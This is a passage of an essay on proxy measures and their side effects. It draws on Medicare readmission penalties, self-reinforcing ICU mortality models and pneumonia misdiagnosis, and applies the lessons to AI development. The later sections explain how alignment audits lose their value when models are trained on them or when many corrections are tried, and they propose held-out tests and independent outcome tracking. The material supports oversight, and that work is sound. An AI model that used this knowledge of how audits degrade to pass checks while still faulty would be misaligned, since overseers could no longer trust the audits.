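For pneumonia, the fall in hospital deaths cancels out the rise after discharge. For heart failure, the combined death rate rose by about one percentage point. The penalties may have contributed, or hospitals may have stopped admitting milder cases, which would leave sicker patients in the figures. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports a similar pattern. During the penalty period, pneumonia deaths were close to what earlier trends predicted, but heart failure deaths were 0.67 percentage points higher than predicted among white patients,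 though not significantly higher among Black patients.

HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates* reports that the government's advisers at the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission found no increase in deaths, contrary to an earlier study of 115,000 heart failure patients. The claim that the penalties increased deaths is therefore unproven, though the evidence for it is stronger for heart failure than for pneumonia. Researchers could not settle the question even with millions of records, because the policy applied to nearly all hospitals at once. If the government had started with a random half of them, researchers could have compared the two halves directly.

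### Predictions that change the record

In all these cases the outcome data were accurate, but a prediction can also corrupt the data that people would use to check it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive comfort care instead of treatment, and die. The hospital then records a death, and the next version of the model learns that patients like this one die.

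The effect on the records could be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model wrongly flags a fifth of the other 900, and those 180 patients all die because doctors trusted the prediction. The hospital now has 280 deaths on record, and its records show no false alarms because everyone the model flagged has died.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about a tenth of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the record to say the patient had died, then updated the model on the altered records. The share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose with each update. But the ranking score that the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model stayed flat, because the model still put patients in roughly the right order of risk even as more of them crossed its threshold for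 predicting death. In one comparison, a model they never updated did better than one they kept updating on the altered records.

The damage slowed when doctors trusted the model less, and when the original, uncorrupted records were kept in the training data. The best remedy was to leave out of that data every new patient whom the model had predicted would die, which worked almost as well as knowing exactly which records were wrong. Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case, and no real doctor would withdraw treatment from everyone a program flagged. An AI company can create a milder version of the problem by using one automated judge both to correct a model and to count its remaining faults, because any fault the judge misses will be neither corrected nor counted.

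### Balancing measures

A balancing measure can reveal damage that a target hides. After the complaints about the antibiotic rule, American accreditors extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. Another measure now counts patients who are treated for pneumonia but probably do not have it. MIMS's *Inappropriate pneumonia diagnosis common, potentially harmful for hospitalized older adults* (2024) defines them as patients with fewer than two signs or symptoms of pneumonia, or with a chest scan that does not show it.

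*Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* applied this measure to 17,290 patients in 48 Michigan hospitals and found that 12 per cent of those treated for pneumonia met the definition of inappropriate diagnosis. Older people and those with dementia were at higher risk. A hospital that tracks both speed and misdiagnosis can see whether improving one worsens the other. The study does not show that measuring misdiagnosis makes it less common.

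Somebody also has to think of the right measure. Hospitals that practised tight glucose control watched for low blood sugar and missed the extra deaths. A developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval could track how often people later regret taking the chatbot's advice, with a separate figure for users who seem vulnerable. If the developer then trains the model to reduce expressions of regret, they become a second target, and the developer will need another balancing measure.

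### Audits kept out of training

The Anthropic experiments are the most direct evidence for keeping some tests separate from training. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models have some broad fault, and a new audit fails 80 per cent of the faulty models and 5 per cent of the sound ones. A model that passes then has an 83 per cent chance of being sound. If the developer trains on similar cases until only 10 per cent of the faulty models fail, and the other figures stay the same, that chance falls to 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance before the audit.

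An audit can lose its value even if no one trains on it. If a developer tries 20 useless corrections and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. This matters more as AI speeds up the search for corrections. Anthropic has used AI agents to propose and test corrections for ten kinds of alignment failure. It calls the results an early positive sign, but cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. A developer could let agents use one set of tests without limit and reserve a second set for the final candidate. Ideally, the people holding the second set would not know how the developer made its corrections.

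### Outcomes that someone else records

Even a well-kept audit of a model's behaviour does not measure what happens to people afterwards. The best data on that often come from organisations with no stake in the result. The National Center for Health Statistics ran the emergency department survey for general purposes, so hospitals had little reason to adjust their answers to protect their antibiotic scores. Medicare could follow patients after they left hospital, which made it possible to check whether a policy that reduced readmissions had also increased deaths. In *Achieving the Potential of Health Care Performance Measures*, Berenson, Pronovost and Krumholz (2013) argue that as more policies come to depend on performance measures, governments should invest in sound ones to limit unintended harm.

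Independent records do not supply a comparison group, as the readmission dispute shows. An AI company could provide one by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two versions of a model and giving a health service or statistics office a list of who used which. Either could then compare the groups' hospital visits, earnings or deaths for years after the company had retired both versions. The company would not need to share users' conversations.
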